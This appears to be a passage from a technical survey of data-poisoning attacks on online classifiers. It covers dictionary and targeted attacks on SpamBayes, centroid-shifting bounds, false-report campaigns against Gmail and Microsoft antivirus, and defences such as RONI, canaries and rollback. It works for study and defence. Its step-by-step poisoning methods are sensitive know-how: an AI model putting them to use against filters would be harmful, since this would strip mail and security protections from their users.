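Random errors affect a word about as often as it occurs, so they hardly change its score. But an attacker can put the same rare word into every message. An attack of 101 messages has little effect on the scores of common words, because thousands of earlier messages outweigh it, but a rare word's score is based on very little evidence.

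Even honest mistakes can do more harm than the middle column suggests. Evaluations at the time had shown near-perfect results for filters trained on perfect labels, but *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008) reported that users' labeling mistakes can harm such filters. Real users' mistakes also cluster on newsletters and business mail, so the words in those messages get far more than their share of wrong labels.

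SpamBayes has some protection for rare words. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, explains that the filter mixes the raw score with a neutral score of 0.5. If $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, the default settings give

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{1+N(w)} \times 0.5 \;+\; \frac{N(w)}{1+N(w)}\,P(w).$$

A word that has occurred once, in spam, gets a score of 0.75 instead of 1. This stops one chance occurrence from dominating, but the neutral score carries only as much weight as a single message. It has almost no effect against 101 attack messages, and the rare word in the example still scores 0.90.

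To classify a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the remaining $n$ scores with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests:

$$I = \frac{1 + A - B}{2}, \qquad A = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln f(w)\Big),$$

where $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, and $B$ is the same as $A$ with $1 - f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. $A$ is close to 1 when the words point to spam, and $B$ is close to 1 when they point to legitimate mail. By default, the filter labels a message legitimate if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

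Suppose a short legitimate message has five scored words, three like the word in the second row of the table and two like the word in the third. Before the attack, $I$ is about 0.0004, well within the range for legitimate messages. After it, the three more common words score 0.51 and the filter ignores them. The two rare words each score 0.90, which makes $I$ 0.97, so the filter classifies the message as spam. The attacker only had to make the more common words neutral to remove them as evidence. A real message has more words, including words in its header, which the attacker may not be able to imitate.

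### The dictionary attack

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this weakness in an indiscriminate attack on SpamBayes. They imagined an organisation that retrains its filter every week or so on everyone's mail. The attacker can write the body of a message but not its header, and the filter always learns the attacker's messages as spam.

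This is a clean-label attack, because the messages are unsolicited, and may contain ordinary advertising, so they are correctly labeled as spam. Vetting training data therefore has to involve more than checking the labels. Graham-Cumming had recommended regular retraining to counter attacks on filters, but this attack poisons the filter through retraining.

The attacker wants every word in the victim's future mail to look like spam. Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, so the attacker loses almost nothing by adding more, and the ideal message would contain every possible word. (Nelson later noted that because the filter ignores neutral words, raising one word's score can occasionally lower a message's total.) No one can write that message, so Nelson and colleagues tried two approximations, the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary and the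 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list includes slang and common misspellings that people use in email but dictionaries leave out.

They took their mail from the TREC 2005 corpus, a public test collection of 39,399 legitimate and 52,790 spam messages based on the archives of the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and measured the damage on held-out messages. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would be better off without a filter that inaccurate, and if they switch it off, the spammer's advertisements also get through.

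Barreno and colleagues later gave a fuller breakdown for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% poison. After the Usenet attack, the filter classified only 47% of legitimate messages correctly, labeling 24% as spam and 29% as unsure. After the attack using the Aspell dictionary, it classified 66% correctly. In a simulated ideal attack, which included every word, it classified only 4.6% correctly.

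Nelson and colleagues qualified the 1% figure, because a message that contains a whole dictionary is enormous. When its messages made up 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker had written about 86% of the text. An operator could easily notice this, or refuse to learn from messages with tens of thousands of different words. SpamAssassin, another popular filter, already had a rule against messages with too many unique words.

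An attacker could respond to a limit on message length by splitting the dictionary into ten parts and sending each part 101 times. Each word would get the same number of false appearances, but the attack would take 1,010 messages, about 9% of the training set. The limit therefore doesn't make the attack impossible, but it makes the attacker's share of the mail a more accurate measure of the effort involved.

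It isn't clear that spammers ever did this on purpose. In his thesis, Nelson reproduces several real emails full of rare words, some with no advertisement, and calls them suspiciously similar to these attacks. The emails could also have been failed attempts to evade filters.

### The targeted attack

Nelson and colleagues also tried to block a single message. In their example, a company wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. It sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. If bids follow a standard template, the attacker can guess many of the other words too.

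The researchers picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and simulated an attacker who guesses each word of the target with a fixed probability. The attacker added 300 messages to a training set of 5,000, an increase of 6%. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its classification of 12 of the 20 targets. That rate of 60% is rough because there were so few targets.

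Partial guesses work because the spam scores of guessed words rise much more than the scores of missed words fall. The missed words' scores fall slightly because the attack adds spam messages that don't contain them. For example, if a word appears in 5 of 5,000 spam messages, adding 300 messages without it lowers its rate in spam only from 0.100% to 0.094%.

Barreno and colleagues repeated the attack on 35 targets with about 1,000 training messages and 1% poison. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter misclassified 70% of the targets, labeling 5% spam and 65% "unsure". The practical harm depends on what happens to "unsure" messages. If they stay in the inbox, the customer will still see most of the bids. An attacker who knew every word got 86% of the targets classified as spam.

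All of these attacks block legitimate mail. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009), from the same group, added one that lets spam through. The filter must learn some of the attacker's messages as legitimate, which a spammer could arrange by marking them "not spam" from other accounts. According to Nelson, an attacker who controlled less than 10% of the training data could get almost 90% of the chosen spam delivered.

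### Reject On Negative Impact

To stop the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. The filter tests each new message before learning from it, by measuring how much worse it would make a small trial filter:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training data to train on, and another 50 to test on.
2. Train one trial filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
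3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second trial filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with fresh samples until there are five results, and average them.
5. Reject the new message if the average damage is too large.

The small training samples make the damage easy to see. One more message makes little difference to a filter trained on 10,000. But a trial filter trained on only 20 has no data on most of the words in the test messages, so it gives them a neutral score of 0.5. Adding one dictionary message labelled spam raises that score to 0.75 for every one of those words that is in the dictionary.

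The researchers tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 trials of each. About half of the 50 test messages were legitimate. Every dictionary message made the trial filters classify at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages correctly on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced that number by more than 4.4. With a threshold between these two values, RONI rejected every attack message and no ordinary spam. The researchers called this small experiment preliminary.

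RONI couldn't distinguish the targeted attack messages from ordinary spam. The attack messages use words from one future message that isn't in the test sample, so training on them has little effect on the measured accuracy.

Barreno and colleagues ran a larger test in 2010, using three pairs of samples with 100 training and 100 test messages each. They also replaced the hand-picked threshold with one based on the measured effects of 50 ordinary messages, and rejected a new message if its effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median. RONI again rejected every dictionary attack message, and each one's effect was more than five standard deviations from the median. But it rejected only 7% of the targeted attack messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. The table shows how often the filter still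 classified the target correctly.

| Share of target's words guessed | Target correct, no defence | Target correct, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

The defence helps most against a well-informed attacker, whose messages contain more ordinary words and so do more visible damage. Even then, about four in five targets are misclassified.

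RONI also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking. In the larger test, it rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of spam. After training on the remaining messages, the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail fell from 97% to 95%, but the share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suggest that training on some ordinary messages makes a filter less accurate.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. In the original design, each new message requires training five new trial filters and running 250 test classifications, even if the operator reuses the trial filters trained without that message. In the larger test, RONI made training about a hundred times slower. The researchers hadn't optimised their code, and they retrained full filters where a count-based filter could add one message to its totals. Even with both improvements, a large mail service would still have to run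 the test classifications for every report it learns from.

RONI can also conflict with the purpose of online learning, which is to adapt to new messages. Barreno and colleagues warn that a new kind of spam may look more like legitimate mail than like older spam. Learning from it would then make the trial filters worse on the old test messages, so RONI would reject the examples that the filter needs. The researchers couldn't say how often this would happen in practice.

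The design has two further weaknesses. The samples come from the existing training data, so they are only trustworthy if the attacker hasn't already poisoned it. And since RONI judges messages one at a time, an attacker can try to keep the harm from each one just under the threshold. That threshold has to allow some harm, because in the first experiment even ordinary spam made the trial filters correctly classify up to 4.4 fewer legitimate messages.

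Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that doesn't reject any messages. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so they used half of the training data to reset the filter's two cut-offs after training. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate messages as spam, but even with 1% poison it labelled almost all real spam as unsure.

### Moving a class average

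Nearest-centroid classifiers store averages instead of counts. Suppose a class has $n$ examples, and an attacker wants to move their average by a distance $\delta$. The attacker adds $k$ points, all at distance $D$ from the original average in the desired direction. The new average has moved by $kD/(n+k)$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$k = \frac{n\,\delta}{D - \delta}.$$

To move the average halfway to the attacker's points ($\delta = D/2$), the attacker must add as many points as there are honest examples, whether that is 1,000 or a million. A long history of honest examples therefore protects an average, but it doesn't protect a perceptron.

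The protection depends on limiting $D$. If the attacker can place points ten times as far away as the average has to move, 112 of them are enough to move it that far against 1,000 honest examples.

A small shift in the average can change how the filter classifies a message. Suppose the average legitimate message sits at 0 and the average spam message at 10, so the boundary between the classes is at 5. To get messages at 6 through, a spammer has to move the legitimate average just past 2, which moves the boundary just past 6. If the filter has learned from 1,000 legitimate messages, this takes 251 typical spam messages falsely reported as legitimate.

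Many online learners give up this protection in order to follow drift. They replace the shrinking step $1/n$ with a fixed step size $\eta$:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \eta\,(x - \mu).$$

Each new example now has the same influence, however many came before it. After $k$ consecutive poisoned points at distance $D$, the average has moved by $D\,(1 - (1-\eta)^k)$. With $\eta = 0.001$, 693 such points move the average halfway to them.

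### Kloft and Laskov's bounds

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) shows how far an attacker can push an average under different rules for forgetting old data. The paper studies a web server's detector, which stores the average of normal requests and raises an alarm for any request further than a radius $r$ from that average. The detector learns only from requests it accepts, which limits $D$.

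The attacker has an exploit, a request that would take over the server, but it lies outside the radius. To get it accepted, the attacker first sends harmless requests that drag the average towards the exploit. The best request at each step lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit. The accepted region moves with the average, so the next request can be a little further out.

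If the detector keeps all its data and began with $n$ points, the $k$-th attack point moves the average by about $r/(n+k)$. Measure the total movement after $i$ points in radii and call it $D_i$. Then

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad i \ge n\,(e^{D_i} - 1).$$

The number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the average. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph found this in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later gave a new proof. If the average starts with 1,000 points, an attacker needs at least 1,718 more to move it by one radius and more than 147,000 to move it by five.

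A detector that never forgets can't keep up with changes in traffic, however. Kloft and Laskov therefore looked at detectors that hold the number of points at $n$ and drop an old one whenever a new one arrives. If the detector removes a point's worth of the current average each time, which is the same as using a fixed step size of $1/n$, every attack point moves the average by $r/n$. Then

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n},$$

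and five radii take only 5,000 points. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, and dropping the oldest is no safer.

They had hoped that dropping the stored point closest to the new one would help, since this keeps the data varied. The attacker can exploit this rule by choosing a stored point to remove, then placing the new point as far as possible in the desired direction while keeping the chosen point its nearest neighbour. In simulations with 100 stored points, the average still moved at a steady rate. The attack sped up as the number of features increased, and with 100 features this rule did worse than the simple fixed step.

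#### When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Now suppose a fraction $\nu$ of the points are poisoned and the rest are honest, with their average still at the original centre. With a fixed step of $1/n$, and distances in radii, the expected movement changes at each step according to

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{i+1}] = \mathbb{E}[D_i] + \frac{\nu}{n} - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[D_i].$$

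The attacker's points push outward by the same amount each time. The honest points pull back harder the further the average has moved. The two forces balance at

$$\mathbb{E}[D_i] \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

and the average can be expected to go no further, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move it by about 0.05 radii, and one with 20% can move it by 0.25. The window size $n$ affects how fast this happens but not where it stops.

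Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound. The comparison is a little unfair, because the exponential bound allows the attacker to supply all the traffic. But for a busy website, it is more realistic to assume that the attacker has to compete with honest users, and then the attacker's share of traffic matters more than the total number of poisoned points.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in an earlier version of the same paper, tested the bound using real web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 types of exploit. They calculated that, with 1,000 training requests, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. They then simulated the whole attack for the exploit that needed 15.2%. It failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, very close to the calculated value. That much traffic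 would be hard to generate on a popular site but might be easy on a quiet one.

These exploits were all close to the normal traffic, between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary. Over such short distances, the exponential bound offers hardly any extra protection. To move the average of a 1,000-point detector by 0.18 radii, an attacker needs at least 197 points if the detector never forgets and 180 if it uses a fixed step. Long memory helps against attacks that look very different from normal traffic, but attackers have good reason to avoid those.

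#### A limit on false alarms

The calculation with mixed traffic assumes that the detector accepts every honest request. But as the average moves, some honest requests fall outside the radius. The detector doesn't learn from them, which weakens the pull back to the centre and speeds up the attack.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is an early form of automatic rollback. The operator monitors the share of honest requests that set off an alarm. If it exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the system discards the current average and loads a safe earlier one. In the 2010 version it also stops learning for a while. With this rule in place, the expected movement stays below

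$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

If the attacker controls 5% of the traffic and false alarms are limited to 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 in the ideal case.

The researchers measured false alarms on a held-out set of 500 honest requests. They chose the limit of 0.5% so that small, harmless disturbances wouldn't keep triggering it, but 0.5% of 500 requests is only two or three false alarms. For real systems, they suggest storing incoming data for a period such as 24 hours and letting the detector learn from it only when there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate with confidence, though the detector then adapts a day late.

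The proof also assumes that honest traffic stays centred where it was before the attack. If honest traffic drifts, the false-alarm rate rises just as it would under attack, and the system could then keep reloading an outdated average until someone supplied a new starting point.

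## Online classifiers in large services and the attacks reported on them (2013 to 2018)

The attacks on SpamBayes and centroid detectors were simulated. Meanwhile, large companies were running simple online classifiers on live traffic, with far too many training examples to check by hand. Google published unusually detailed accounts of how it trained and released such models, and both Google and Microsoft reported attacks on systems that learned from data supplied by outsiders.

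### Google's model for ad clicks

Google uses an auction to decide which ads appear with search results, and one input is the estimated probability that the person searching will click on each ad. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described the system that made these estimates. The system used logistic regression with billions of weights, made many billions of predictions a day, and learned from the clicks and non-clicks that followed. Each example typically had a few hundred non-zero features, so an update involved only a tiny fraction of the weights.

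The system gave each weight its own learning rate. For weight $i$ at step $t$ it was

$$\eta_{t,i} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta + \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{t} g_{s,i}^2}},$$

where $g_{s,i}$ is the slope of the loss for that weight at step $s$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. A weight that has already had many updates moves slowly, while a new one moves fast. Compared with a single shared rate, this reduced the chance of ranking an unclicked ad above a clicked one by 11.2%, at a company that considered 1% a large improvement.

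Giving each feature its own learning rate also makes rare features easier to poison. Suppose a feature has appeared with 10,000 ads, of which people clicked 200. McMahan and colleagues' approximation puts the sum of its squared slopes at about 196. With $\beta = 1$, a false click on an ad that the model gave a 2% chance moves the feature's weight by about $0.065\alpha$. The same click moves the weight of a brand-new feature by about $0.49\alpha$, between seven and eight times as far. SpamBayes had the same weakness with rare words. In some of Google's models, half of all features occurred only once in billions of examples, and the researchers tested a filter that ignored a feature until it had occurred more than once or twice. They wanted to save memory, but with such a filter an attacker must also repeat a made-up feature a few times before it has any effect.

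The training program kept more information than the copies of the model that Google sent to many data centres to answer queries. To make those copies smaller, the algorithm set weak weights to exactly zero. For each feature, the training program still stored a running total, from which it computed the weight, and the history that determined the learning rate. An operator who has saved only an old serving copy can put it back into use, but needs a full checkpoint, including the running totals and learning-rate history, to resume training from the same point. Storage is not much of an obstacle, because McMahan and colleagues found that they could store each value in 16 bits with no measurable loss, or 2 gigabytes for a billion values.

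### Testing on each example before learning from it

Google usually measured these models by progressive validation instead of on a held-out set. When an example arrives, the model makes a prediction, and the system compares it with the label before the model trains on the example. This takes almost no extra computation, because the update needs the prediction anyway. Each test uses the newest data, as real queries do. Using every example for both testing and training also helps Google detect very small improvements. Google totalled the results every hour and broke them down by country, query topic and page layout.

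Blum, Kalai and Langford, in *Beating the Hold-Out*, had introduced the method in 1999 and proved that it can be as reliable as a held-out set of the same size. Let $\hat\epsilon$ be the error rate measured over $m$ examples, and $\bar\epsilon$ the average true error rate of the $m$ successive models that faced them. Then

$$\Pr\big[\hat\epsilon < \bar\epsilon - a\big] \le \exp(-2a^2m).$$

With 10,000 examples, the chance that the measured rate is more than two percentage points too low is at most 0.03%. The proof allows each model to depend on all the earlier examples, but not on the one it is about to be tested on. An attacker who studies the current model and then writes the next example breaks that condition. Like the perceptron's mistake bounds, this bound covers the whole run and gives little information about the latest model.

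McMahan and colleagues warned against reading the raw numbers on their own, because the logarithmic loss of even a perfect model depends on how predictable the clicks are. The best achievable loss is 0.69 if every ad has a 50% chance of a click, and 0.10 if every ad has a 2% chance. Click rates vary between countries and over the day, so the team always compared a model with a baseline model on the same data.

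### Progressive validation on a poisoned stream

That comparison is fair only if the labels are correct. Progressive validation tests the model on labels from the same people who supply its training labels, and some of them may be attackers.

Suppose a spam filter receives 100,000 labelled messages an hour and misclassifies 1% of them. A spammer starts a new campaign and uses other accounts to report 2,000 of its messages an hour as legitimate, while honest users supply the other 98,000 labels. At first the filter correctly classifies the campaign as spam, but progressive validation counts these classifications as errors because they contradict the false reports. If 50 false reports are enough to change the filter's classification, the measured error rate in the first hour is 1.03%. After that, the filter's classifications match every false report and the measured rate falls to 0.98%, which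 is lower than before the attack, even though the filter now lets the whole campaign through.

If the operator suspects a problem and tests a clean checkpoint on the same stream without letting it learn, the checkpoint will disagree with all 2,000 false reports. Its measured error rate will be 2.98%, compared with 0.98% for the poisoned filter. With true labels, the two rates would be reversed. An operator who trusted progressive validation would therefore keep the poisoned filter.

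Breaking the results down, as Google did, might expose the attack for a short time. If the campaign falls in a category with 4,000 labelled messages an hour, half of them falsely labelled, the measured error rate in that category rises from 1% to 1.75% in the first hour. It then drops to 0.5%, so an operator who looks only for rising error rates would miss the problem. Measuring errors on a fixed set of vetted examples avoids this flaw, but the set becomes outdated and the measurement has sampling error.

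The same problem could arise with ads, because anyone who searches can supply a label by clicking or not clicking. But McMahan and colleagues reported no attack on their system.

### Attacks that operators have reported

Bursztein described at least four large-scale attempts by spammers to skew Gmail's classifier with false "not spam" reports between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't say how many reports they sent or whether any of the attempts worked. Gmail combined a large linear classifier with a deep learning classifier, a reputation system and other methods, so skewing one of them wouldn't necessarily have got spam delivered.

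Besides a cap on each user's reports, Bursztein suggests giving less weight to each further report from the same user. If a user's nth report counted 1/n as much as the first, 1,000 reports from one account would together count as much as about 7.5 first reports. A spammer can get around this by using more accounts. Bursztein writes that such limits are common across the industry and have helped create a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses.

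In an earlier study, Ramachandran and colleagues analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found 1.1 million accounts that spammers might have taken over to vote "not spam". With that many accounts, spammers could stay within any per-account limit by casting one vote from each. The researchers instead grouped accounts by their behaviour, and estimated that this method wrongly flagged 0.17% of honest accounts. Nobody had confirmed each suspected account, but the study is evidence from a working service that spammers used vote gaming on a large scale.

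Attackers also use feedback to suppress things they dislike. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. Bursztein groups this with data poisoning, but he doesn't describe any classifier that learned from the ratings. His advice, which does apply to classifiers, is to check that feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before using it to impose a penalty.

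#### Poisoned antivirus files at Microsoft

In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Jia and Batchelder of Microsoft described an attack that caused the company's antivirus software to begin flagging three harmless programs as malware on 7 March 2013. The programs were a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility. The error affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected it within eight hours.

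*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes an attack on a Microsoft system that automatically wrote signatures, which are patterns for recognising malicious files, based on files that outsiders had submitted. The system wasn't an online linear classifier. The attacker inserted fragments of existing signatures into about 300 clean files and submitted them through the anonymity network Tor to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many companies' antivirus products. Microsoft's system treated the files as disguised malware and wrote a signature that matched clean code.

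Other antivirus companies also flagged the files and passed them on. Their agreement was weak evidence that a file was malicious, because they were all reacting to the same planted fragments. Two crafted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, an organisation that evaluates antivirus products. Even a test set maintained by someone else can pick up poisoned examples through the same channels as the training data.

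From 29 April, attackers submitted about 2,000 junk files, some of which nearly caused another false alarm. Microsoft responded by detecting crafted clean files automatically, requiring a stricter match for one type of signature, and monitoring reports from customers' computers for anomalies. Batchelder and Jia also predicted that an attacker could make an antivirus product block a program of the attacker's choice. They searched three months of records for such an attack and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. They also looked for faked reports from customers' computers and found none.

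Microsoft could correct the error by withdrawing individual signatures, but an operator can't remove the effect of a false report from a perceptron or a logistic regression model as easily.

### Releasing a new version and keeping the last good one

Google generally did not let a model change while it was answering queries, partly because this made debugging and quality control difficult, as *TensorFlow-Serving* (Olston, Fiedel and colleagues, 2017) explains. Instead, one program kept training the model and wrote out new versions, sometimes every few minutes, and a separate program served one of them. This restores some of the delay between training and release that fully online learning removes.

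*TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google used that pause. Before a model's first release, a team tested it on held-out data and then on a share of live traffic, where the team could measure results such as app installs. After that, the system automatically compared each updated version with a fixed quality threshold and with a baseline, such as the version in use. If a new version failed either check, the system alerted the team and kept the previous version in service.

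The fixed threshold guards against gradual decline. Suppose a filter starts at 98% accuracy, and a new version passes if its accuracy is no more than 0.1 percentage points below the current version's. An attacker could then reduce accuracy to 93% over 50 releases without failing any comparison. A fixed minimum of 95% would stop the decline after 30 releases.

Baylor and colleagues report that the thresholds had to be loose, because models that learn from changing data vary from one version to the next and people start to ignore alarms that go off too often. In their experience, most bugs caused changes dramatic enough for loose thresholds to catch, though they acknowledge they may have missed subtler problems. A poisoner has good reason to cause a subtle problem. Their checks on incoming data were also mainly for errors such as missing features or values of the wrong type, which a false spam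 report would not normally contain.

No product team asked for automatic validation when Google first built it, and few switched it on, partly because a failed check could leave them serving an old model. Teams became keen on validation after a production problem that it would have prevented, and Google planned to turn it on by default. According to TensorFlow's *Towards ML Engineering* (2020), thousands of people at Google's parent company used the platform, and it powered hundreds of products.

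Olston and colleagues describe another check, called a canary. The old version still answers every query, while the new one receives a copy of a sample of them, and the operator compares the predictions. Bursztein recommends the same for spam filters. The comparison doesn't need labels, so false reports can't corrupt it directly. If the new version accepts a spam campaign that the old one blocked, the two will disagree whenever the sample includes those messages. Ordinary drift in the data also causes disagreements, so someone still has to decide which version is right.

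If a flaw gets past the canary, the operator can have the serving program load a specific older version, which Olston and colleagues call "presumably safe". The rollback ends when training has produced a newer, safe version. Rolling back changes only the model that answers queries, so if the training program continues from its poisoned weights, its next version will also be poisoned.

Google Play's system for ranking apps learned from hundreds of billions of examples, and training it from scratch could take several days. New versions therefore started with some of the previous version's parameters, a practice called warm-starting. If an attacker has corrupted those parameters, the effect can persist in new versions even after the false examples have dropped out of the training data.

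## Attackers who adapt to a linear classifier as it learns, and the filters and guarantees against them (2018 to 2025)

The people who attacked Gmail and Microsoft's antivirus system probably couldn't see inside the models. Starting in 2018, researchers studied how much more an attacker could do by watching a linear classifier's weights and choosing each example based on their current values.

Adapting to the classifier as it learns helps an attacker little against naive Bayes, where the order of the examples doesn't matter, but more against the perceptron and logistic regression. Kloft and Laskov had already studied an attacker who tracks a moving average and chooses each new point based on its current value. Researchers later extended the idea to classifiers trained by gradient descent, then looked for defences that withstand it.

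### Harm to the final model and harm along the way

The semi-online and fully online attackers of Wang and Chaudhuri differ in what they maximise. Let $f(w)$ be the error rate of a classifier with weights $w$, and let the stream have $T$ examples. The semi-online attacker maximises $f(w_T)$, the error of the final model, and the fully online attacker maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t),$$

the total error over the whole run. The semi-online goal suits an attack on a company that trains on a stream and then releases the result.

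Wang and Chaudhuri tested both attackers on logistic regression with streams of 400 examples from four data sets: artificial two-dimensional points, images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, images of sandals and boots, and emails from the Spambase collection. Each classifier started from weights trained on separate clean data and reached more than 90% accuracy without an attack. The attackers had to keep every feature between −1 and 1. On all but the two-dimensional points, attacks that accounted for the stream's order were highly effective and did more damage than attacks that ignored the order or only flipped labels.

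The most damaging time to attack depended on the learning rate. With a constant rate, or one that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, attacks on the final model concentrated on the end of the stream. With a rate that shrinks as $1/t$, they concentrated on the beginning. By the 400th example, the step under this schedule is 1/400 of its original size, compared with 1/20 under $1/\sqrt{t}$, so later honest examples can repair little and early poison is nearly permanent. This is also the worse case for rollback, because every later checkpoint contains the damage.

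Wang and Chaudhuri found that the $1/t$ schedule was the most vulnerable of the three, and that the final model was easier to damage than the whole run. They suspected that both results arose because the outcome depended on a small number of examples. They therefore recommended averaging the weights over the second half of the stream, a method related to Freund and Schapire's averaged perceptron, but left open how well this resists attack.

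### Why a limit on input length is not enough

In 2019 Wang and colleagues asked how quickly a semi-online attacker can turn a logistic regression model into some other model of the attacker's choice. The learning rate $\eta$ is constant, and the operator's only defence is to reject inputs longer than $R$. Call the attacker's target $w^*$. They proved that an attacker can bring the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of it using

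$$K > C \log\!\left(\frac{\|w^*\|}{\epsilon}\right)$$

poisoned examples, where $C$ depends on $R$, the learning rate and the weights involved.

The logarithm appears because each poisoned example can remove at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 10%, it takes 22 examples to cover 90% of the distance, 44 to cover 99% and 66 to cover 99.9%, so the attacker needs only 22 more examples each time to get ten times closer. The length of the clean stream doesn't appear in the formula either, so a long clean stream protects this model no better than it protects a perceptron.

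When $R$ is small, $C$ is roughly proportional to $1/(\eta R)$, so halving the permitted length or the learning rate about doubles the number of examples needed. But a tight limit on length also rejects clean examples. The theorem also assumes a worst-case order, in which the attacker can place all the poison after the clean examples, with none in between to pull the weights back.

### What a filter has to block

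Wang and colleagues then analysed three stronger filters. They mainly used a symmetry of logistic regression: the example $(x, -1)$ causes the same update as $(-x, +1)$. Each example can therefore be described by the vector $z = yx$, and each update adds a positive multiple of $z$ to the weights. Whatever the attacker does, the total change in the weights is a sum of accepted vectors $z$ with positive coefficients.

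Let $u$ be the change the attacker wants. If the filter accepts every short vector in the direction of $u$, the logarithmic result applies and poisoning is fast. If all the accepted vectors lie inside some convex region that a ray from the origin in the direction of $u$ never enters, then no number of poisoned examples will produce the target. (For fast poisoning, $u$ starts from the weights after the clean stream. For impossibility it starts from the weights before the stream, because the honest examples contribute to the sum too.)

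Between these cases, the outcome depends heavily on which inputs the attacker can use. Wang and colleagues give an example with a single weight, which the attacker wants to raise from 0.5 to 1. An attacker who can choose any input up to 10 needs one example. If every input must be exactly 10, the attacker needs at least 8, and if it must be exactly 20, at least 551, because the model is already confident about such extreme inputs and hardly learns from them. If the input must be exactly 2.5, the first example pushes the weight to 1.058, past the target, and further copies push it higher.

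#### A trusted labeller

Suppose the attacker can supply inputs but someone else labels them. If the labeller never errs and uses a linear rule, labelling $x$ as $+1$ when $v^\top x > 0$ and $-1$ when $v^\top x < 0$, then every accepted example has $v^\top z > 0$. No accepted example can therefore lower $v^\top w$, so the attacker cannot reverse a good classifier.

An attacker who must label every example correctly can still tilt the classifier. Let the true rule use only the first feature, so $v = (1, 0)$, and let the model have weights $(1, 0)$. The attacker cannot reach the target $(-1, 0)$. But the target $(1.1, 5)$ requires the change $(0.1, 5)$, which has a small positive component along $v$, so the logarithmic result applies. The new classifier decides mostly by the second feature, which has nothing to do with the true class. If inputs point equally often in every direction, it misclassifies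 43% of them. Correct labels therefore give only limited protection, at least until more honest examples arrive.

#### The centroid and Slab filters

The other two filters reject outliers. Both use the class averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. The distance-to-centroid filter accepts an example if $\|x - \mu_y\| \le \tau$, that is, if the input lies close enough to the average of its labelled class. The Slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two averages. With $\beta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, it accepts an example if

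$$|\beta^\top (x - \mu_y)| \le \tau.$$

The limit on length still applies in both cases. The table gives the conditions that Wang and colleagues proved, written for a Slab attacker who wants to push the weights against $\beta$, as an attacker normally would to reverse the classifier.

| Filter | Poisoning is fast if | The target is unreachable if |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit only | always | never |
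| Distance to centroid | $\tau$ exceeds the length of $\mu_+$ or of $\mu_-$ | $\mu_+$ points against $u$, $\mu_-$ points along $u$, and $\tau$ is no larger than either one's projection on $u$ |
| Slab | $\tau$ exceeds the size of $\beta^\top\mu_+$ or of $\beta^\top\mu_-$ | $\beta^\top\mu_+$ and $-\beta^\top\mu_-$ are both at least $\tau$ |

Suppose the positive and negative classes have averages at $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, and the Slab filter tolerates a distance of 1.5 along the line between them. It then accepts positive examples only if their first feature is between 0.5 and 3.5, and negative examples only if it is between −3.5 and −0.5. Every accepted example raises the first weight, so an attacker cannot lower it. If the filter tolerates a distance of 2.5 instead, it accepts an input with a first feature of −0.5 and a positive label. That example lowers the weight, so the attacker can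 poison the classifier quickly.

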